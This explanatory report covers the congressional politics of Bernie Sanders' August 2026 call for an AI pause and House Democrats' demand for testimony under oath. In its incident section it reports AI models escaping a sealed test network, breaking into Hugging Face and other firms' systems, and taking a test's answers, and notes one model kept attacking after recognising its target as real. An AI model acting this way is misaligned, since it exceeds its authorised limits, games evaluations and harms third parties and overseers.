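# The politics in Congress and the 2026 elections around Bernie Sanders' call for an AI pause

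## How Congress stood on AI in early August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. The same day a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. An AI pause here means a halt to developing more advanced AI systems, whether voluntary or required by law.

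One willing committee chair could meet the demand for a hearing, but a pause would need either the consent of the companies or an act of Congress. In August 2026, Sanders and Casar both sat with the minority.

### Party control, the recess and the election

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. The U.S. Senate's table of party divisions lists 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents for the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025. Both independents, Sanders and Angus King of Maine, caucus with the Democrats, so the minority could count on at most 47 votes. The Republican margin was proportionally thinner in the House, where the Office of the Clerk's *Find Your Representative* page showed 218 Republicans, 212 Democrats, one independent and four vacant seats on 4 August. The independent, Kevin Kiley of California, caucuses with the Republicans, according to Ballotpedia's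 *Everton Blair Jr. takes office* (2026).

Congress was mostly away when Sanders sent the letters. ASA's *This Week in Congress* (2026) reported that the House had left on 23 July and was due back on 31 August. The Senate held only a pro forma session that day, a brief sitting that keeps the chamber formally open. Senator John Boozman presided and the Senate did no business, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2026). The Senate's next working day was 14 September, so Sanders' warning of Senate action could not lead to a vote for at least five weeks.

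The midterm elections, on 3 November, were twelve weeks away. Voters would choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate. Democrats had won 215 House seats in 2024 to the Republicans' 220, according to PolitiFact's *The 119th Congress*, so they needed a net gain of three for a majority. Cherry Bekaert's *Structure of the House of Representatives* (2026) called the House the chamber more likely to flip, since the president's party almost always loses seats there at midterms. The Senate was harder to win. Democrats needed 51 seats there, a net gain of four, because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties. The AI industry was also putting money into these races, partly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

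### Who can call a hearing, issue a subpoena or schedule a vote

The majority party chairs every standing committee in both chambers, and the chair decides which hearings to hold and when. The ranking member, who is the minority party's senior member on the committee, has no power over that agenda. House rules let the minority call its own witnesses for at least one day, but only once the chair has scheduled a hearing. If there is no hearing, minority members can hold an informal forum and invite whom they like, but a chief executive can decline the invitation without legal penalty.

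Most witnesses come to hearings voluntarily. A subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents, can compel those who refuse. A House committee can issue one by majority vote, and most House committees have delegated the power to their chairs. Many Senate committees require either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, which gives the minority some ability to block a subpoena, though it needs support from members of the majority to issue one. Speaker Johnson does not run the committees, but chairs rarely defy the leadership on a matter this big, which is why Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) addressed their letter to him and asked him to work with the committees.

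The majority party also controls the floor. In the House, the Speaker and the majority leader decide which bills come to a vote, with the help of a Rules Committee that their party dominates. The one way around them is a discharge petition, which can force a vote on a bill that a committee has held for 30 legislative days if 218 members sign it. The 212 Democrats needed six more signatures to do this, and a petition cannot force a committee to hold a hearing. In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, set the schedule.

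### The votes a pause law would need

A bill needs 218 votes to be sure of passing in a full House of 435. With four seats empty, 216 would have been enough if every member voted, so Democrats voting together would have been four votes short.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. The final vote there also takes only a simple majority, but most bills cannot reach it until 60 senators agree to end debate, a step called cloture. Using this requirement to stop a bill is called a filibuster. Sixty votes are easy to find when both parties want something. On 3 August, senators voted 89 to 4 to end debate on taking up the bill that would carry a stopgap funding measure (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2026). Without that agreement, 60 votes are hard to find, even for the majority party. On 6 August, Thune put off a vote on the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, until September. The Block's *Senate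 delays Clarity Act vote until after August recess, Thune confirms* (2026) reported that Democrats and some Republicans had balked, which left the bill's supporters a month to look for 60 votes.

A pause bill that passed both chambers would have gone to President Donald Trump. It would have become law if he signed it, or if he left it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress was in session. If he vetoed it, Congress could have overridden him with a vote of two thirds of those voting in each chamber.

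| Step | Votes needed if all sitting members vote | Democrats and allied independents | Votes needed from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 216 | 212 | 4 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 288 | 212 | 76 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 47 | 20 |

These figures overstate support for a pause, because they assume that every Democrat would have voted for one. Casar had not been asking for a pause. Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* described his work on AI as an effort to spread its economic gains and protect workers and consumers, rather than to slow its development.

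Sanders could still introduce a bill. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026), he could realistically deliver only messaging bills and public pressure before the election. Sponsors introduce messaging bills mainly to state a position, with little chance that they will become law. Any bill still pending when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 will die, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

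The election could change Congress's ability to investigate AI companies much more than the prospects for a pause law. A Democratic House could subpoena the same chief executives without approval from the Senate or the president. A pause law would still face the Senate's 60-vote requirement and a veto from Trump, whose term runs to January 2029.

### The incidents and warnings of July and August

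Sanders and the House Democrats were reacting to about four weeks of news. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, disclosed that an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on its own, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent came from an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had weakened their usual tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed network, but they got out to the internet and into Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test.

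OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". In updates on 28 and 29 July, it said it had shut the prototype down and found that its models had also used a small number of outside accounts, but that it had found nothing else of comparable severity. It had also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the models' behaviour independently. A second company, Modal Labs, came forward on 29 July. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the model had exploited a customer's code on Modal's platform, but that the platform itself had stayed secure.

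OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest was in April, and the affected organisations had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

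On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a security weakness in a third party's service during testing. It too attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star, quoted Irregular as saying that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no "sandbox escape" (a breakout from a sealed test environment). Three companies had made disclosures within about two weeks, but two of those disclosures traced back to the same fault at Irregular.

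How alarming these incidents were depended on what one blamed for them. Anthropic described its own as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the field's word for getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. The company had an obvious interest in that reading, and its own account partly undermines it. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after producing reasoning that identified its target as real, while the newest stopped. OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to access left open by mistake, since its models made their own way out of containment. If the problem is careless testing, rules for testing would do much to fix it. A pause makes sense mainly to someone who thinks the companies cannot reliably control what they are building. The letter to Meta released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), dated 7 August, treated the problem as one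 of careless testing and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

On 6 August the journal *Science* published work by scientists at the Arc Institute in Palo Alto, who had trained an AI model on patterns in natural DNA and used it to design viruses that do not exist in nature. Zimmer (2026), writing in the New York Times, reported both the hope of new medicines and the fear that someone might design a dangerous pathogen the same way. The viruses in the study infect only bacteria. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Used A.I. to Design New Viruses* pointed out that the researchers had already posted an early version of the paper the year before. The study complicated federal policy because it used an AI model to design new viruses, while the Trump administration had concentrated on risky research with natural pathogens, as Axios' *Now AI can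 create new viruses* (2026) noted.

The next day OpenAI announced that it was holding back part of its work on Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying the dangers of its models. In cybersecurity, that level means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person directing it. No earlier OpenAI model had gone above "High", the next level down. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

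Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported the slowdown, which The Next Web described as the first time a major laboratory had voluntarily slowed a model over cyber risk. It was much more limited than an AI pause, because OpenAI suspended only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and planned to keep developing the model under those rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

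Meanwhile, people inside the industry had begun to talk openly about slowing down. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", in a reply that Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

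Sanders could fairly cite the petition as proof that the people closest to the technology were worried, but it is weaker support for his actual request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so each may favour a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. The petitioners therefore wanted an international arrangement backed by Washington. Sanders, by contrast, was writing to three companies, and he left out Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also had staff who signed.

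### What the 119th Congress had and had not passed

Congress had done little on AI, and nothing on how companies build or test advanced models. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of bills as of 3 August, shows one as enacted. That bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice. Two more bills had passed one chamber each. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, and in June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots.

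In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban building the large computing sites that AI uses until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal review of AI products before release. This differs from an AI pause because companies could keep developing models with the computers they have. By August the bill had not advanced beyond introduction.

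Bipartisan proposals were milder and unfinished. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) listed its main subjects as transparency, audits and federal preemption, meaning federal law would override state law. Obernolte chaired the House Republican Policy Committee, so the draft had a sponsor in the majority's leadership, but he and Trahan had not yet formally introduced it.

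The executive branch had been more active than Congress. Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI in June, and around the end of that month his administration lifted export controls on two Anthropic models. That ended a standoff that *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says widely affected AI politics.

The main AI bill in the Senate was the Commerce Committee's framework for the most advanced models. Senators from both parties were negotiating it and had not yet agreed on mandatory safety testing or the extent of government oversight. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Capitol Hill on 29 July. Cruz used the committee's last session before the recess, on 5 August, for children's online safety. According to Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*, he postponed the committee's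 work on the framework until after the recess, which left seven weeks between the Senate's return and the election.

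## Sanders' letter to the three chief executives

Sanders addressed his letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He shared it first with Axios, which reported it in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). In under two pages, he argued that the companies were losing control of their technology, that each had promised to stop or slow down if its systems became too dangerous, and that they should now keep those promises. The Next Web singled out his phrase "stand by your words" because Sanders was holding the companies to their own published principles. That made his demand harder to dismiss as fear of technology, and anyone can check his quotations against the companies' policies.

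### The evidence that companies had lost control

Sanders (2026) began with the new viruses and warned that such work "in the wrong hands" could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. This was an odd opening for a letter to these three companies, because the Arc Institute had trained the model that designed the viruses, and none of the three had lost control of anything in that study.

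Sanders' claim about the break-in at Hugging Face was better supported. He called it "a clear violation of federal law", though he did not say which law or who had broken it. He then wrote that models at Anthropic and Meta had "similarly escaped their control". "Similarly" overstates the likeness, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed network, while Anthropic's and Meta's had used internet connections that people had left open by mistake.

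Sanders also quoted Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, who had said the incidents "should serve as a wake-up call". He added that top scientists at the companies had asked for "a safety mechanism—a pause button". This is a fair summary of the employees' July statement, but Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause".

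### What Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had promised

Anthropic made its pledge in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. In the passage Sanders quoted, the company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay the release of new ones, or both, whenever it was scaling too fast to follow its own safety procedures. PC Gamer quotes a different sentence from the original commitment with the same meaning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

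Sanders described the pledge accurately but did not mention that Anthropic had withdrawn it more than five months earlier, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor said the company had replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. One Anthropic executive had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

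Anthropic (2026) explained more fully that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It had hoped that clear evidence of a crossing would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous, and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The report described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

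The company could have kept the pledge by defining the strictest safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, along with safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In a note on a revision in April, Anthropic (2026) said it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it.

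In August Anthropic could choose to pause, but no longer promised to. Sanders called the companies' conduct "a betrayal of your own stated commitments". In Anthropic's case, it would be more accurate to say that the company dropped its promise as it became difficult to keep.

Sanders also quoted Meta accurately. In an earlier version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Meta has since replaced it with an undated second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In that version, the sentence Sanders quoted starts the same way but ends with a promise to carry out a list of measures, and the entry for critical models is "Develop with Mitigations".

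The change is smaller than it looks, because Meta still commits to continue developing such a model only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In practice, that could require a halt. But the list of measures sets a vaguer test, that catastrophic risks must be "within acceptable levels", and Meta's own officers assign the risk level and decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

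The third quotation, "halt further development", comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The instruction applies to models at the Critical level in any of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Sanders wrote that OpenAI had promised to halt until strong safeguards were in place. The halt itself lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it could do long before building them. But a separate passage requires effective safeguards during the development of such models, so his paraphrase is fair to the policy as a whole.

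The policy also lets OpenAI's leadership overrule the internal group that recommends safeguards. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

Of the three promises, only OpenAI's clearly still applied in the words Sanders quoted. Its condition was also the closest to being met.

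### Whether AI had reached a critical threshold

Sanders wrote that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold" and quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", as support. He did not mention the model Astra, although OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That announcement was far better evidence for his case than the CIA head's remark, because it was based on the company's own test.

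On 10 August, Sanders' claim still went further than OpenAI's. Three weeks later, the company confirmed the claim for one model, Astra, which it said had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack. The attack could run commands on a user's computer when they opened a web page.

The three companies' promises set different tests, so one model at one company did not put all three in breach. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do. The sentence from Meta also required that the company be unable to mitigate the risk. Anthropic's old pledge compared the growth of its models with its ability to follow its safety procedures. Sanders treated these as a single threshold, and he offered no evidence beyond the testing incidents that Meta or Anthropic had reached theirs.

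OpenAI's promise also did not amount to the pause Sanders wanted. The company had stopped some training before he wrote, but it gave the details only on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was then still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued throughout, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

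It is debatable whether this counted as a "halt". OpenAI could say that on 7 August it had not yet rated Astra Critical, and that it had stopped the activities that did not meet its new security rules. A critic could reply that the company was writing the rules for a Critical model while developing one. Either way, the promise concerned a particular model and its safeguards, while Sanders was asking for much more.

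### The request and the threat

Sanders asked the chief executives to "Pause AI development", but did not say how long the pause should last, which systems it should cover or what would allow work to resume. It was unclear, for example, whether he meant only the training of more powerful models or also improvements to existing ones. The promises he quoted were narrower and tied a pause to safeguards that could end it.

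The threat was just as vague. Sanders warned that unless the companies acted promptly, he and his Senate colleagues would. He named no colleagues, set no deadline and mentioned no bill, and only he signed the letter.

Sanders' letterhead identified him as ranking member of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. The post gave him staff and a platform, but not control of the committee's agenda. He had used it to publish a report finding that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. He also sat on the Budget, Environment and Public Works, Finance, and Veterans' Affairs committees, but not on the Commerce Committee, where senators were negotiating the main AI bill.

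The companies knew, as Sanders did, that he lacked the votes to pass a law that autumn. They had more reason to read the letter as a sign of what he would campaign for, and of what a Democratic majority might ask them after November, than to fear a law. On 3 September Sanders followed the letter with a bill that again called for a pause and would permanently ban superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans across almost all intellectual tasks.

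### From data centres to AI development itself

Sanders had been building up to this demand for eight months. In December 2025 he warned in an op-ed of "unimaginable changes" and promised recommendations to Congress, according to The Next Web. He also became the first member of Congress to support a data centre moratorium. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that most Democrats asked about the idea at the time rejected it.

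Sanders called for the moratorium again at Stanford University on 20 February 2026, to "slow down the revolution and protect workers". *'Slow this thing down'*, Gambino's report for the Guardian, describes a talk mainly about jobs and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Sanders told the students that AI was neither good nor bad in itself and that what mattered was who would benefit. Ro Khanna, the progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, appeared with him and had many of the same worries, but did not want a moratorium. Khanna preferred to "steer" AI, partly by requiring data centres to use renewable energy and less water.

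Five days later Sanders set out his case on the Senate floor, in a speech the Congressional Record prints as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026). Most of it concerned workers, children, inequality and electricity. He also said that humans might lose control of AI, which he admitted "may sound like science fiction". He announced a bill against new data centres and said AI had to slow down to "give democracy a chance to catch up". So in February he already wanted to slow AI itself, but he proposed to do it by restricting the construction of data centres.

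Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", although it would stop data centre construction rather than AI training. The ban would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in its economic gains, and that data centres did not raise utility prices or harm communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

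The announcement recalled a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Sanders' August letter also asked for a pause, with the Senate to act if the companies refused.

Sanders defended the bill in the Wall Street Journal. His article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, discussed jobs, companionship, privacy, deepfakes and the environment before the risk of human extinction. He also cited a poll in which 65% of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities, which helps to explain why he started with more familiar concerns. People can see data centres and blame them for their electricity bills, but few have any direct experience of an AI model that its makers cannot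 control.

Sanders' emphasis shifted from construction to AI development at an event he hosted in the spring, "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His panel included the AI researcher David Krueger, the Chinese experts Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), a podcast episode recorded on 4 May, played clips from the event. In one, Sanders said that given the risk of extinction one might have expected "a pause on AI development" while people worked out how to make the technology safe. He also asked why countries had not agreed a treaty, as they had for nuclear weapons. He did not mention construction in that passage.

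Public ownership remained part of Sanders' campaign. He spoke at the National Press Club in Washington on 8 June, and during the year he proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Common Dreams described as giving the public "a direct ownership stake" in the largest AI companies. The proposal fits awkwardly with a pause, since the public would own shares in companies Sanders wanted to stop from building their next products, but it is consistent with his older complaint that a few billionaires control the technology and take the profits.

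By 10 August, the balance of February had reversed. The letter to the chief executives does not mention jobs, workers, electricity or data centres.

### The arguments against a pause, and Sanders' answers

The objection closest to the companies' own position is that none of them can risk stopping alone, which Axios had reported in July. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its pledge. Sanders knew the argument well, since his March announcement had quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporting a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

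The letter did not answer this objection directly. Writing to three companies at once was a partial response, but an agreement among them would still have left out Google and every foreign developer. Sanders' threat of legislation was a better answer. A law would bind all American developers equally, so a company that sincerely wants to slow down but fears its domestic rivals has a reason to support one. The objection therefore counts against a voluntary pause much more than against a compulsory one. OpenAI also showed that a company can slow part of its work alone when it adopted new security measures that it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

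A law would not bind China, and conservatives pressed that point hardest. In the Townhall article *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development*, Bolt (2026) argued that AI's benefits probably outweigh its risks and the United States should lead rather than surrender its position to China. Bolt also suspected that industry leaders had a commercial motive for their warnings, since fear attracts attention and investment.

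Sanders had replied to the China argument in his February speech, saying "we should not be racing with China or anyone else" to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. That reply works if the main danger is a system nobody can control, because such a system would threaten Americans whoever built it. It is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to remain controllable and to give the leading country military and economic power. Sanders also proposed an export ban and a treaty. The ban, part of his March bill, would deny American equipment to countries without safeguards, but it could not stop China from using chips it made itself. A treaty would deal with the problem more fully, which is presumably why he invited Chinese experts to his panel. But the president would have to agree to one, and two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. Sanders told the panel's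 audience that there had been no serious discussion of the threat in the Senate.

The sharpest criticism from the left came from people who share Sanders' hostility to the AI industry. The podcast's hosts, the linguist Bender and the researcher Hanna, thought speculation about machines that do not exist had distracted him from present harms. Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, had recently been impressed by a press conference he held with union leaders on AI and labour. But she objected that talk of extinction gives "all the agency" to an imagined future machine and takes responsibility away from the people who build and sell AI. She also doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, which exist and which people control. Bender added that in nuclear treaties governments make promises about their own actions, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover private companies.

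Bender's point raises a complication but not a fatal one, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges governments to police private industry. The complaint about responsibility is stronger, and the July incidents supported it. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, which made it harder to call the loss of control imaginary, but people had weakened the models' refusals, misconfigured the test environments and, at Anthropic, failed to notice for months. Sanders wrote that "the model hacked into another company's computers" and called this a crime, but he did not say who should answer for it.

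In his speeches, Sanders treated extinction and unemployment as parts of one problem, in which a handful of rich men make decisions for everyone else. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that talk of extinction is a distraction, but it is harder to find in the August letter, which does not mention workers.

### Conservative coverage and the companies' silence

Conservative outlets mostly reported the letter neutrally, and one was more careful about the pledges than Sanders was. Berkemeyer's Daily Wire report, *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies 'Pause AI Development' 'In The Interest Of Humanity'*, noted that Anthropic had withdrawn its statement in February and that Sanders had not specified what Congress would do. It also pointed out that his demand conflicted with the Trump administration's emphasis on American leadership and competition with China.

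Other reports made the threat sound more definite than it was. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) reported that he and his colleagues would introduce legislation, though his letter did not say so. Bannister (2026), in *Senator Sanders Warns Tech Giants*, for the conservative site NewsBusters, wrote that Congress would force a pause. Bannister also attributed the hacking to "rogue AI users", although the models did it during the companies' own tests. Bolt mistook the new viruses for computer viruses.

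None of the three companies had replied publicly when The Next Web published its article on 10 August. A Chinese report on the letter, 鲍's *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta*, included a statement from Anthropic, about the testing incidents rather than the letter, that better monitoring and continued alignment research could overcome such risks. OpenAI's account of its training pause on 18 August came closest to addressing Sanders' request, but it cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra as the reasons and did not mention him.

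## The House Democrats' call for testimony under oath

Casar and his colleagues sent three letters on 10 August. In one they asked Speaker Johnson for hearings, and in the other two they put written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* noted that nearly all the coverage went to the first letter, although the other two contained sharper questions. The companies could answer those two without any Republican's permission.

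### The letter to Speaker Johnson

Nineteen House Democrats signed the letter to Johnson. Casar led it with Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the ranking member of the Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, according to her office's *Ramirez, Casar Lead Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). One signatory, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is the District of Columbia's delegate and cannot vote on the passage of bills.

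Several signatories are well-known members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organisation of left-wing House Democrats. They include Casar, who chairs it, Ramirez, Rashida Tlaib, Ro Khanna and Summer Lee. But the signatories wrote under their own names, not the caucus's, and most of its nearly 100 members did not sign. Another signatory, April McClain Delaney of Maryland, belongs to the New Democrat Coalition, a more centrist and business-friendly group.

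Casar and colleagues wanted the hearings to explain what had caused the testing incidents, what failures or "potential negligence" at the companies had led to them, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. Chief executives are well placed to explain the causes, but they have good reason to be guarded about negligence, which could expose their companies to lawsuits, and a commercial interest in how Congress regulates them. The members also asked to hear from independent experts, which would help with both problems.

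The members did not name the chief executives they wanted to testify. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, took them to mean Altman and Amodei, but the letter refers only to the country's "largest" AI companies. The letter describes the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta's, although *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), the press release from Casar's office, mentions all three companies. The letter also says that Anthropic's models "left the testing environment", without explaining that people had left the internet connection open. A separate letter to Anthropic, sent the same day, explains this correctly.

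The members then wrote that AI threatened to displace millions of workers, that AI executives themselves had predicted unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression, and that companies were already citing AI when they laid people off. This evidence is thin, because executives who predict mass unemployment are also advertising how powerful their products are, and a company that wants to cut staff may blame AI because that sounds better than blaming weak sales. The predictions are still a good reason to question the executives under oath, since the executives would have to defend or withdraw them.

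The jobs argument is only loosely related to the rest of the letter, because none of the three things the members wanted explained concerns employment. It reflects Casar's own priorities. Three days earlier, he had introduced a bill with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, and The Next Web reported that he had also suggested a tax on AI companies. Sanders' letter did not mention jobs.

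The members' harshest words were for Congress, which they said had "completely failed to respond to the threats posed by AI development". That is too strong for AI as a whole, since Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it is accurate for the development and testing of advanced models. The members did not propose a law in the letter or endorse an existing bill, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced in late July. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing.

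Sanders had already decided what should happen, but the House members wanted the facts first, which made their request easier to support. Khanna, who had declined to back a data centre moratorium in February, could sign without changing his position, and so could a member who thought better testing rules would be enough. The request also required much less of the majority, since a Republican chair could hold a hearing and still oppose every bill that came out of it. However, a hearing alone would not have slowed any company down.

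Casar had been asking for a hearing since July, when he called for one on OpenAI alone, Common Dreams reported. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) instead asked Altman on 31 July for a briefing, which does not have to be public or under oath.

### The letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

Casar led both letters to the companies with Doris Matsui of California. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reported for Reuters that 29 lawmakers had signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 the letter to Anthropic. All 22 also signed the OpenAI letter, so the two letters had 29 signatories in total. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, correctly wrote of "51 signatures between them", but the article's summary wrongly turned these into 51 House Democrats.

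The letter to Johnson adds only two new signers, Tlaib and Norton. In total, 31 people signed at least one of the three letters, and 17 signed all three. Thirty of the 31 were voting members, or about one in seven House Democrats.

| Letter of 10 August | Signatories | Numbered questions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Speaker Johnson | 19 | None | None, but asks for hearings "immediately" |
| To Sam Altman, OpenAI | 29 | 23 | 24 August |
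| To Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 22 | 17 | 24 August |

The 12 people who wrote to the companies but not to Johnson did not necessarily oppose hearings. Both company letters say Congress must hold hearings, conduct a full investigation and set federal safety rules. The 12 included Pramila Jayapal, Casar's predecessor as chair of the Progressive Caucus, and two members of the New Democrat Coalition, Angie Craig of Minnesota and Bill Foster of Illinois.

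The members mainly asked each company to publish its logs, the detailed records of what the models did during the incidents. Until then, nearly everything Congress knew came from the companies' own announcements. Outside experts could have used the logs to check those accounts.

In their letter to Altman, which Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published in full, the House Democrats first ask when the test began, when the agent reached the internet, and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed first. Other questions concern the company's wider record. In question 13, they ask how often in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. The answer would show whether incidents like the one in July had happened without becoming public.

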